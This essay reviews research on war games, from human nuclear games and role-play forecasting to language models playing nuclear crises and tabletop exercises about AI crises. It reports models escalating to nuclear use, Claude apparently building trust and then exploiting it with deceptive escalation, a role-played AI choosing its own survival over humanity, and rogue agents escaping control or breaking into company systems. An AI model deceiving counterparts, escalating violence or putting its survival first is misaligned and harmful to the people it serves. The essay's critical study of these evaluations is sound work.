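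The board game took about four hours, compared with one hour online, and the players sat around a table. Lakkaraju and Reddie (2019), in *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis*, list 50 board games played by students, faculty and professionals at four events in California, London and elsewhere. Letchford and colleagues kept only 32 board games in their final data, after dropping unfinished games and those that project members had joined. They report one clear difference between the versions. Orange, the country without nuclear weapons, won much more often than its two rivals on the board, but the three countries won about equally often online. With so few board games, this may be luck, and even a real difference would not show that experts are more careful, since many of the board players were students.

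Players in the online games answered questions about their backgrounds, which allows a rough comparison. Those who said they knew about nuclear issues had about 26 percent lower odds of being the first to use a nuclear weapon, but the evidence for this is weak. Women had about 28 percent lower odds than men, and the evidence for this is somewhat stronger. National security work experience had no clear effect on who went first, but players used high-yield weapons more often in games that included more people with such experience. Reddie and Goldblum tested many traits in several ways, so one or two of these results could easily be due to chance.

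Their results for whether each player ever used a nuclear weapon add nothing to this. The published figures match exactly what counting each game twice would give, so the analysis apparently recorded both Green and Purple as having used one whenever either did. The figures for first use do not have this problem.

These differences are much smaller than the one in older accounts of Pentagon games, in which business executives and undergraduates were more willing than officials to use nuclear weapons. SIGNAL is a poor test of those accounts because knowledge of nuclear strategy may matter little on a map of hexagons, and an online player who once worked in national security is very different from a cabinet secretary. In the cyber experiment, nuclear and cyber experts used the cyber weapon, as did students and other lay players, but Schneider and colleagues left a detailed comparison by expertise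 to later research.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments by researchers who had been running such studies since 2019. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war. Their choices depended heavily on the context, on how they think and on personal quirks. If that is right, an experiment may correctly measure a new weapon's average effect on choices and still poorly predict what a particular president would do.

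### What random assignment leaves open

Because Schneider and colleagues used random assignment, they can say that having the cyber weapon made their teams more likely to use nuclear weapons. The experiment does not show that real leaders would react the same way.

In SIGNAL, the same change in weapons was tested in a game and a survey, both with random assignment. The survey showed a large effect, but the game showed no detectable one. If an effect can differ that much between a survey and an online game, it might differ again between the game and a real decision by ministers. Games do have a measurable advantage over surveys, which is that participants understand the scenario better. When Schneider and colleagues gave their scenario to people as a survey, 73 percent answered questions about it correctly, compared with 97.5 percent of those who played the online version. That understanding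 makes players better subjects, though they are still not heads of government.

The designers acknowledge this problem. Reddie (2024) asks in a lecture how anyone can know that the results are representative, and Reinhardt and colleagues list how to validate war games among the key questions for the field. Researchers can't validate a game about nuclear war by comparing it with nuclear wars, but they can have people role-play other conflicts whose outcomes are known and count how often the players make the same decision as the real participants.

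### Role-play against known outcomes

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, began with the case of Contact Energy, an electricity company whose executives role-played the managers of competing generators in 1999, before a new wholesale market opened. The executives found the behavior in the role-play so odd that they ignored it. According to the manager Green interviewed, the real market then developed much as the role-play had, and ignoring it hurt the company.

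In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared three ways of predicting the decisions people make in conflicts. He used six real conflicts, disguised most of them, and wrote or borrowed a short description of each. The forecasters chose the most likely outcome from a list. Some were students who used only their judgment, others were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what other people decide, and the rest, also mostly students, acted the conflict out.

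Each role-player received one part, such as a union negotiator or a finance director, and had to stay in character. The players put on name badges, met the other side, held private discussions and improvised until they reached a decision or ran out of time. That decision counted as the forecast. Most groups needed an hour or less and used no special equipment.

The role-plays matched the real decision 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the game theorists, 28 percent for unaided judgment and 27 percent for picking at random. Green later added three conflicts and dropped one in which the opposing sides never met. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) gives the combined results as percentages of correct forecasts.

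| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel executives disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
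| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did better than the game theorists on all eight conflicts, which would happen about once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good. The 77 academics, managers and others Green surveyed had expected the opposite, with median guesses of 50 percent accuracy for the game theorists and 40 percent for the role-players.

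### Objections to Green's tests

One objection is that the game theorists did not try very hard. Green wrote to 558 people and received usable forecasts from only 21, who were unpaid and spent an average of less than 40 minutes on each conflict. Green replied that they knew he would publish their names, and that those who spent more time or had more experience did not forecast better. However, students who read the experts' explanations rated their use of game theory at an average of 2.2 out of 10. The study therefore compares role-play with what game theorists do when somebody sends them a problem, which is how Green defined the method, rather than with a careful mathematical model.

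Other researchers suggested that Green had picked conflicts unsuited to game theory. He chose the three new ones, including the takeover and the river dispute, to resemble conflicts that game theorists had already tried to forecast. The game theorists scored 39 percent on these three, better than before, but the role-players scored 63 percent.

In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that the first study was biased in favor of game theory and that the game theorists' small lead over unaided judgment might not be real. He was right about the lead, which disappeared in the combined results. But he was not a neutral judge of role-playing, since he had recommended it for years, written four of the original conflict descriptions, and supplied most of the early role-play results.

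A more serious worry is that Green already knew how some of the conflicts had ended when he described them, and his wording may have given hints. All three groups of forecasters read the same descriptions, so hints would probably have raised everyone's score, and they don't explain well why the role-players did better. But they could make 62 percent too high an estimate of how well role-play would predict an ongoing conflict.

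If role-play's lead is real, it probably comes from the interaction between players. Earlier tests found that giving forecasters the role descriptions, without having them act out the conflict, did not improve their forecasts. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's doctoral thesis, collaboration between forecasters did not seem to help either. These findings fit Thomas Schelling's argument, which Green cites in support, that two separate groups can produce results that a single mind would not reach by analysis.

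Expertise mattered little. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found the experts only slightly better, with neither group much better than guessing. Among the role-players, groups that gave the chairman's part to a "natural leader" and the financial parts to people good with numbers did about as well as groups that assigned parts at random. These results are the best available answer to Robert Levine's 1964 complaint about "ersatz people," because students who spent an hour playing steel executives forecast decisions better than the experts did.

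A single role-play predicted the wrong decision almost four times in ten, and seven times in ten for the conflict involving Dutch artists. Green got much better results by taking the most common decision from about ten or more role-plays of each conflict, whereas the Pentagon usually played each game once. Green's method was correct for seven of the eight conflicts.

### From a river dispute to a nuclear war

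Most of Green's conflicts concerned pay or business. Students know roughly what it is like to want more money or to sit through a difficult meeting, and the people they played had faced similar disputes before. But no leader or player has experienced a nuclear war. The lack of past cases also rules out a method that did fairly well in Green's thesis, where forecasters who recalled similar conflicts and based their predictions on what happened in them were correct 45 percent of the time.

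The river dispute is the only one of the eight that came close to war. In 1975 Syria reduced the flow of the Euphrates into Iraq by filling a reservoir behind a new dam. Both countries massed troops on the border, and Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, before Saudi Arabia brought them together for talks. Nine of ten student groups arrived at the real outcome. That is encouraging, but the forecasters who used only their judgment also did well on this case, and the game theorists did better still.

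Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, and they did not go to war with each other. None of the other seven conflicts in Green's studies could have led to war. The studies therefore contain no case in which the correct forecast was that a government would start a war, let alone a nuclear one. Role-players who always settled would have been right about Iraq and Syria, but that would not show whether they could recognize a crisis that was going to end in an attack.

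## Language models as players in nuclear crises

Kesten Green's role-plays predicted best when he ran the same conflict ten or more times, but ten runs of a nuclear crisis with experienced officials would be slow and expensive. Some researchers have therefore used language models as players. These are AI systems trained on text, and a researcher can instruct one to play a leader or a state. A model can play the same crisis thousands of times at little cost, and it writes out a reason for every move. The 15 Taiwan games took 85 people, whereas Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models.

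Language models' results vary widely with the set-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers in one study and launched every time in the English version of another.

### The first studies

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. Each played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each country's moves from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. This description comes from *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the design. All five escalated, tended to start arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common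 than escalatory ones.

GPT-4-Base, the model that escalated most, was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the kind those raters prefer.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

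### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence* in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The countries loosely resembled the superpowers of about 1960. Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, and Beta had a much larger army.

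On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the 44 rungs that the strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965. Each option had a numerical value, but the models saw only its description. Eight concessions ranged from −5 to −95 (complete surrender). The options above zero were diplomatic pressure and conventional war, followed by nuclear signaling (125), a limited nuclear strike (450), a threat to destroy cities (850), and all-out nuclear war (1000).

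The table shows how often each model reached these levels in its 14 games, counting the game against itself twice.

| Model | Nuclear signaling (125 or more) | Limited nuclear use (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

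King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* claims that 95 percent of games saw tactical nuclear use, based on the 20 of 21 games in which at least one player reached rung 450 or higher. But that count includes rungs 850 and 950, which are threats rather than attacks. Payne mentions three occasions when a model threatened a strategic strike when neither side had used a nuclear weapon. If nuclear use never followed in those games, the true figure could be as low as 17 games in 21, or 81 percent.

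When a model chose a nuclear rung, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising the move by one to three rungs to represent an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war (1000), it had chosen a lower rung (950 and 725), and an accident raised its move. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, which it did once. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to the paper's description of GPT as "willing to reach 1000."

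Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Nine open-ended games could run for up to 40 turns, and twelve others had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all eight of its games with deadlines, but in only one of its six open-ended games (counting its game against itself as two). It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, which also differed.

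No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, even when it was losing. The mildest move any model made, returning all forces to where they had started, accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

### Did the models deceive each other?

Payne found that Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time on the low rungs of the escalation ladder. On the middle rungs its actions went further than its signals 70 percent of the time, and on the high rungs they did so 60 percent of the time. He thinks Claude built up trust while little was at stake and then exploited it. Some of Claude's written reasoning supports this. In an essay for King's College London, Payne quotes it explaining that its opponent probably expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation."

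It is less clear whether a false signal could fool an opponent, because the paper describes the timing in two incompatible ways. One appendix describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn. According to another, a model saw its opponent's signal only on the following turn, along with the action. If so, the signal arrived too late to mislead the opponent about the move it described, although a record of kept promises could still make later restraint seem likely.

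Payne's most dramatic example is also weaker than it looks. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then devastated Gemini, which had badly misjudged its opponent and predicted another conventional move. But according to the log, GPT accurately signaled its choice of 725 on the decisive turn, and the accident rule turned that choice into all-out war.

The instructions may also have encouraged some of this behavior. Payne's design required a separate signal and action on every turn, and the models' briefing described Beta's leader as cunning and unpredictable, yet he calls the deception spontaneous. When Gemini, playing Beta, wrote that its unpredictability was a tool, it was partly repeating its briefing. Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its own style in either role. That is a good argument that the models differ, but it doesn't show how any of them would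 behave without such a role.

### The criticism and a reply

Two months later, Panda and Reddie (2026) published a critique, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie helped build the SIGNAL game. They praise Payne's design and blame the headlines more than the paper. They mainly object that treating a contest between models as a war game is a "category error," because war games exist to study human judgment and a game played by models provides data about models.

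Language models' escalation in simulated nuclear crises may not be surprising. Models learn from published writing, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private meetings that are absent from the models' training data. Strategists have also written little about how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war.

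This explanation is plausible, though Panda and Reddie admit that it is uncertain. The 2024 result for GPT-4-Base fits it, because that model had been trained on text but not on feedback from human raters. But it was only one of five models, and it differed from the others in other ways too. Panda and Reddie also credit Payne with the idea that feedback training makes models more inclined to escalate. Payne's main hypothesis was closer to the opposite, that such training might explain GPT-5.2's restraint, which then gave way under a deadline.

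In September, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory replied with *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson 2026). In their own game, AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and could describe any move they liked. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When one side, Red, was given new tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war, and the demonstrations stopped. League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear.

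One study suggests that escalation may come from the goals a game sets and not from the models or their training texts. With only a few runs of each version, it does not claim to have shown this. Payne's game also differed from the study's in two ways, because his models had set goals and chose from a menu. The study proposes a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately. The experiment would be cheap, and the disagreement about what causes escalation will be hard to settle until somebody runs it.

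League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal little about how people would fight. The dispute is mostly over whether to call them war games, which League and Dawson still want to do because they expect AI to take part in real decisions.

### Could restraint win?

Payne's published rules give League and Dawson's suspicion some support. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap. If Alpha launched a full conventional assault (80) and Beta fired a tactical nuclear weapon (450), Beta would gain territory. A side that got five points ahead won outright, and in the games with deadlines, the side with more territory at the end won.

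Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring had no penalty for destroyed cities or dead civilians. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Strategic threats counted for much less until one side had reached 450, so a player who relied on threats had another reason to go that far.

Restraint could therefore work only if the opponent was also restrained. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns, and the game ended almost level. Against a more aggressive opponent, the restrained side steadily lost ground, and would have lost it faster by making a concession. The scenario prompts did not include this formula, but the models were given past moves and their results. The absence of concessions is much less puzzling given that any concession would have lost ground without bringing peace.

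The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, players were told that backing down would make allies defect. In another, about an expected surprise attack, they were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action." Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, in the surprise-attack scenario, where that choice closely followed the briefing.

These rules also undermine some of Payne's larger conclusions. He finds that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage, and he takes this as support for Kahn's theory. But the scoring awarded territory to the side on the higher rung, so the rules largely determined this result.

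People also escalate readily under similar rules. In SIGNAL, where using a nuclear weapon carried no special penalty, human players used one in 73 percent of games. Payne's models are much closer to those players than to Cold War officials, who used nuclear weapons in two of 26 games.

The rules can't fully explain the models' behavior, because all three played under the same rules and behaved differently. Claude reached 850 or more in nine of its 14 games and never went to all-out war, whereas GPT-5.2 was usually restrained until it had a deadline. The schedule may explain part of this difference, since Claude played eight of its games without a deadline and Gemini only four.

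*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) provides a better test of deadlines. It reports 320 games, 20 for each combination of four models and four versions of the game. In the basic version, 65 percent of games ended in war. When the models knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game did. This fits a familiar argument from game theory. A player has no future cooperation to lose in the last round, so it may as well attack. If both players expect that, they have less reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Thomas Schelling and Lincoln Bloomfield had not told their human players when the games would end, for much the same reason.

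### Fifty words, another language, another country

Very small changes to the instructions can also alter the outcome. Elbaum and Panter reran the 2024 design with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and played each version ten times. They changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and tried adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

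| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature from 1.0 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Request to think about balancing goals and risk | 28% |
| Request to think about de-escalation | 57% |

With the last request, there were no nuclear attacks, compared with roughly six across ten baseline runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their results show that a user can make this model less aggressive with a 50-word request. But a different request of that length might make a model more aggressive, and an official under pressure may not think to include the calming one. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so its results don't establish whether the calmer advice was any good.

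In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise Alpha in the last round of an invented contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons ready to fire, and its enemy had none. A launch guaranteed victory with no risk, and Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected it to win. He presented the task as an academic game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. He varied whether Alpha was losing, level or already winning, and ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

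When Alpha was already winning, and so had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs. Five of the other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Switching from English to another language did not always reduce the launch rate. When Gemini Pro 3.1 was winning, it launched in 53 percent of English runs, 13 percent of Japanese runs, and every French run.

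Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in, using the version where Alpha was winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Since the prompt was otherwise the same, a poor translation can't explain the drop. But adding the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, so that apparently harmless sentence had about as much effect as switching the reasoning from English to Japanese.

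The design also rules out fear of retaliation as an explanation for restraint, because the enemy could not retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English unless it was losing. Sonnet played 30 English runs with Alpha ahead. It launched in one of the 13 where it had used moral terms such as "civilians" and in 11 of the 17 where it had not. The moral words may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced both together. Still, the pattern differs from the Cold War games, where players held back but hardly ever gave a moral reason.

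Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight language models for advice in scenarios involving real countries. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and each model answered every version five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

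The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording of the scenario did. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when the model advised North Korea and about 10 percent when it advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because the countries have different nuclear policies. A quarter of the models' explanations of their answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

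The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of these questions, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare set-ups while holding the model fixed.

| Set-up | What the study counted | GPT-5.2's rate |
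|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions | Answers recommending nuclear use | Under 2% |
| Payne's games without a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or more | 100% |
| Touchent's last-round decision, in English | Runs in which it launched | 100% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. Even so, no single figure can describe how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

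### Newer models

Payne tested a version of Claude from May 2025, and Anthropic has since released several newer ones. The later Claude models in Touchent's and Jensen's studies look more restrained, but those studies used different set-ups, so they do not show that the models have improved. To find out, someone would have to run the newer models through Payne's original games. His code is public, and he has said some work on later models is under way.

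*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test from November 2026, asked even newer versions whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Despite the title, this question did not involve a nuclear weapon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 21 when they came from an invented country, and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. Nationality had a weaker effect on Haiku 5.5 and none on Opus 5.5, two other Claude models from the same generation.

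This is a personal blog post about one dilemma, but the gap between 0 and 27 out of 32 is far too large to be luck. It also suggests a problem with studies that use invented countries, as Payne's and Touchent's do, because a model's behavior toward "Beta" may be a poor guide to its behavior toward China.

### Evidence about human leaders

These games provide almost no evidence about how a president would act, because nobody has shown that a model's choices match those of leaders. The existing evidence suggests they don't. Lamparth and colleagues found differences between models and human experts, and Payne's models never made a concession, whereas Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962.

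Payne himself thinks simulations could teach us about human crises only after researchers have compared the models with known patterns of human reasoning. Green's method suggests one way to do this, by having models role-play conflicts whose outcomes are known. But the outcome may be in a model's training data. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A score on famous crises would measure memory as well as judgment, so obscure or recent conflicts would make a better test.

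Models might still help people run better games. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to write scenarios, help Control judge unusual moves, and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. The evidence would still come from human players.

### Evidence about AI advisers

The games are more relevant to AI systems that might advise leaders, because the models are then the subject of study. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) likewise opposes letting AI make these decisions. A model could still influence those decisions by summarizing intelligence or drafting the list of options.

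When war games are used to test language models, a failure is much more informative than a good result. GPT-5.2 looked safe in Payne's open-ended games but used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, which testing only without deadlines would have missed. Inconsistent answers are also a problem, because an official who asks once can't know whether asking again would have produced the opposite recommendation. Consistent answers, however, are not enough to show that a model is safe. In Jensen's study, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

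None of these results transfers directly to a working AI adviser. A defense ministry's system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) goes further and argues that no war game involving language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that use. He supports using war games to look for failures in AI advisers but does not think passing one amounts to a safety case.

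The largest gap in these studies is that no human received advice from an AI. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI could reinforce leaders' psychological blind spots, speed up a crisis and overload them with information. A game between two models can't show whether a president would follow a bad recommendation, notice that it was bad, or ask the question again. To study that, researchers would have to use human players again and give a randomly chosen half of them an AI adviser.

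## Tabletop exercises about AI crises

Since about 2019, researchers have been staging crises caused by advanced AI, with people playing presidents, cabinet secretaries, company executives and sometimes the AI itself. Like RAND's strategists in the 1950s, they worry most about events that have never happened, such as a powerful AI system permanently escaping human control. Smaller accidents have occurred, such as one in July 2026 when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI broke into another company's computers. Exercise designers can compare how companies and governments responded with what earlier scenarios had assumed.

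### Three exercises

Intelligence Rising is a game about the race to build advanced AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed it to let decision-makers test their own assumptions, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The game has five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes sessions of four to five hours, usually with four teams representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Because the teams can surprise each other, the game has the separate centers of decision that Thomas Schelling thought essential.

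The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, bases its exercise on *AI 2027*, its forecast that AI systems will help build better AI systems and become superhuman by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, describes an afternoon spent playing the AI in this exercise. He sat at a table with about a dozen people. Two played the US president and his chief of staff, and another represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable. He rolled dice to determine its values, and the result was that it should choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if the two conflicted.

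RAND runs a series of tabletop exercises called Infinite Potential about artificial general intelligence, which by one common definition is AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 people in each two-hour session. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten runs, with 119 players, of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

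The RAND scenario closest to the events of July 2026 is Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government can't work out who is responsible. The players discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared and advise the president on how to respond. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories for unknown reasons. They then make new recommendations and look back at their earlier ones.

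The four groups had 50 members. Seven were current or former heads of departments or similar senior figures, ten were government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had 11 analysts among its 12 members, and the fourth consisted entirely of current and former officials. Smith and colleagues could have compared these two groups to see roughly how officials and analysts differed, but they reported no such comparison.

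Governments have also taken part in these exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, is based on a full-day exercise that CIGI held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister. The report urges governments to act immediately, though it calls its findings preliminary. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model that criminals use for cyberattacks.

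### What the designers decided

Designers of these exercises have to decide how fast AI improves, whether it turns against people, and who is ahead in building it. Experts disagree about all three, and each choice can determine how an exercise ends.

| | RAND's Robot Insurgency | AI Futures exercise |
|---|---|---|
| How fast AI improves | Written in: within about a year, agents can take over factories | Written in: the pace forecast in *AI 2027* |
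| Whether AI turns against people | Written in | Dice set the AI's values, and its player decides how to act on them |
| Who leads in AI | Written in: much as in 2025 | Written in: the United States has more computing power than China |
| What other governments do | Nobody plays them | Players decide |
| What is left to the players | Advice to the US president, partly chosen from prepared options | Moves for a government, a company or the AI |
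| Public record | A summary of the scenario, players and themes | Accounts by individual players |

The AI Futures exercise is also circular. A blogger's teaching guide, *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*, reports that the forecast drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises. Later players take the speed of AI progress from that forecast, so a game that ends in a crisis in 2027 does not confirm it.

One player reported that two variants of this exercise had opposite results. In the first, the designers made the American president unusually capable and unusually worried about AI. The United States led an agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. China's loss may be explained by its having less computing power and influence to bargain with, and by the game starting only about nine months before AI became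 superintelligent. But one of the designers thought China could have played more boldly. With only one game of each kind, nobody can tell whether the result came from China's position or from the person playing China.

Readers of the discussion in RAND's European exercise could also easily mistake part of the scenario for a finding. In the first turn, players could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, which depended on the government. In the second turn, this pressure no longer helped because the designers introduced an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The loss of influence is an important problem to discuss, but it was part of the scenario rather than something the players discovered.

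### One finding, taken apart

Smith and colleagues' first conclusion from Robot Insurgency is that the government would need to identify the attacker quickly. All four groups debated who was responsible, and their advice depended on the answer. That all four did so is weak evidence, because the designers built the first turn around an attack that nobody could trace and invited players to consider who had done it. A hundred more runs with the same design would probably produce the same finding.

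The players' reasoning about how to respond is more informative. They saw that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They wanted to treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare to stop a Chinese move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to secure networks and keep the AI from spreading. A president who wrongly blamed China could drive away the partner he needed most. Even this idea was not entirely the players' own, since the scenario already mentioned military options against suspected states. The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centers and protecting military communications.

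In the second turn, all four groups wanted to cooperate with China. Nobody played China, so nobody could refuse, demand something in return or suspect a trick. The exercise is reasonable evidence that American officials and analysts would want a private channel to Beijing in such a crisis. It does not show whether Beijing would use that channel, which would take at least a second team to test.

Smith and colleagues usefully report how many groups raised each point. Two of the four groups discussed how the public might react. Only one pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications networks the government needed to organize its response. If RAND had run the exercise only once, with one of these groups picked at random, it would have had a three in four chance of missing this point. Repeating the exercise helped here, even though it added nothing to the finding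 about attribution.

### What carries over from nuclear games

Players in nuclear games generally knew what their weapons could do. In Proud Prophet, Blue also had a written strategy, a chain of command and checklists for the president. But players in RAND's AI exercises did not know which machines were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut them down selectively, or how much harm a shutdown would do. They asked for plans and rules of engagement that did not exist.

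In Proud Prophet, it is hard to separate Blue's judgment from the plan it was following. An AI exercise mostly avoids that problem because its players have no doctrine to follow. But this also makes them depend more on the options and explanations that the designers give them. And if governments write the plans that these players requested, later officials may behave quite differently, so the results could go out of date much sooner than those of a game based on an established strategy.

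A larger difference is that the AI in an AI crisis may make its own decisions. Robert Levine's complaint about "ersatz people" applies more strongly here. An American playing a Soviet general was at least a human playing another human, and could consult specialists. Adler had to play something cleverer than any person, and he admits that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's. Weaker plans might make such a crisis look too easy to survive. But a facilitator can also overcorrect by ruling that nearly everything the AI tries will work. The player who described the two variants thought that AI could take effective control early in the game by persuading people, but was unsure whether real systems would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises.

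A language model could play the AI, which would suit it better than playing a president. But it would still have the abilities and habits of today's models, while a scenario about superintelligence is meant to explore a system with different ones.

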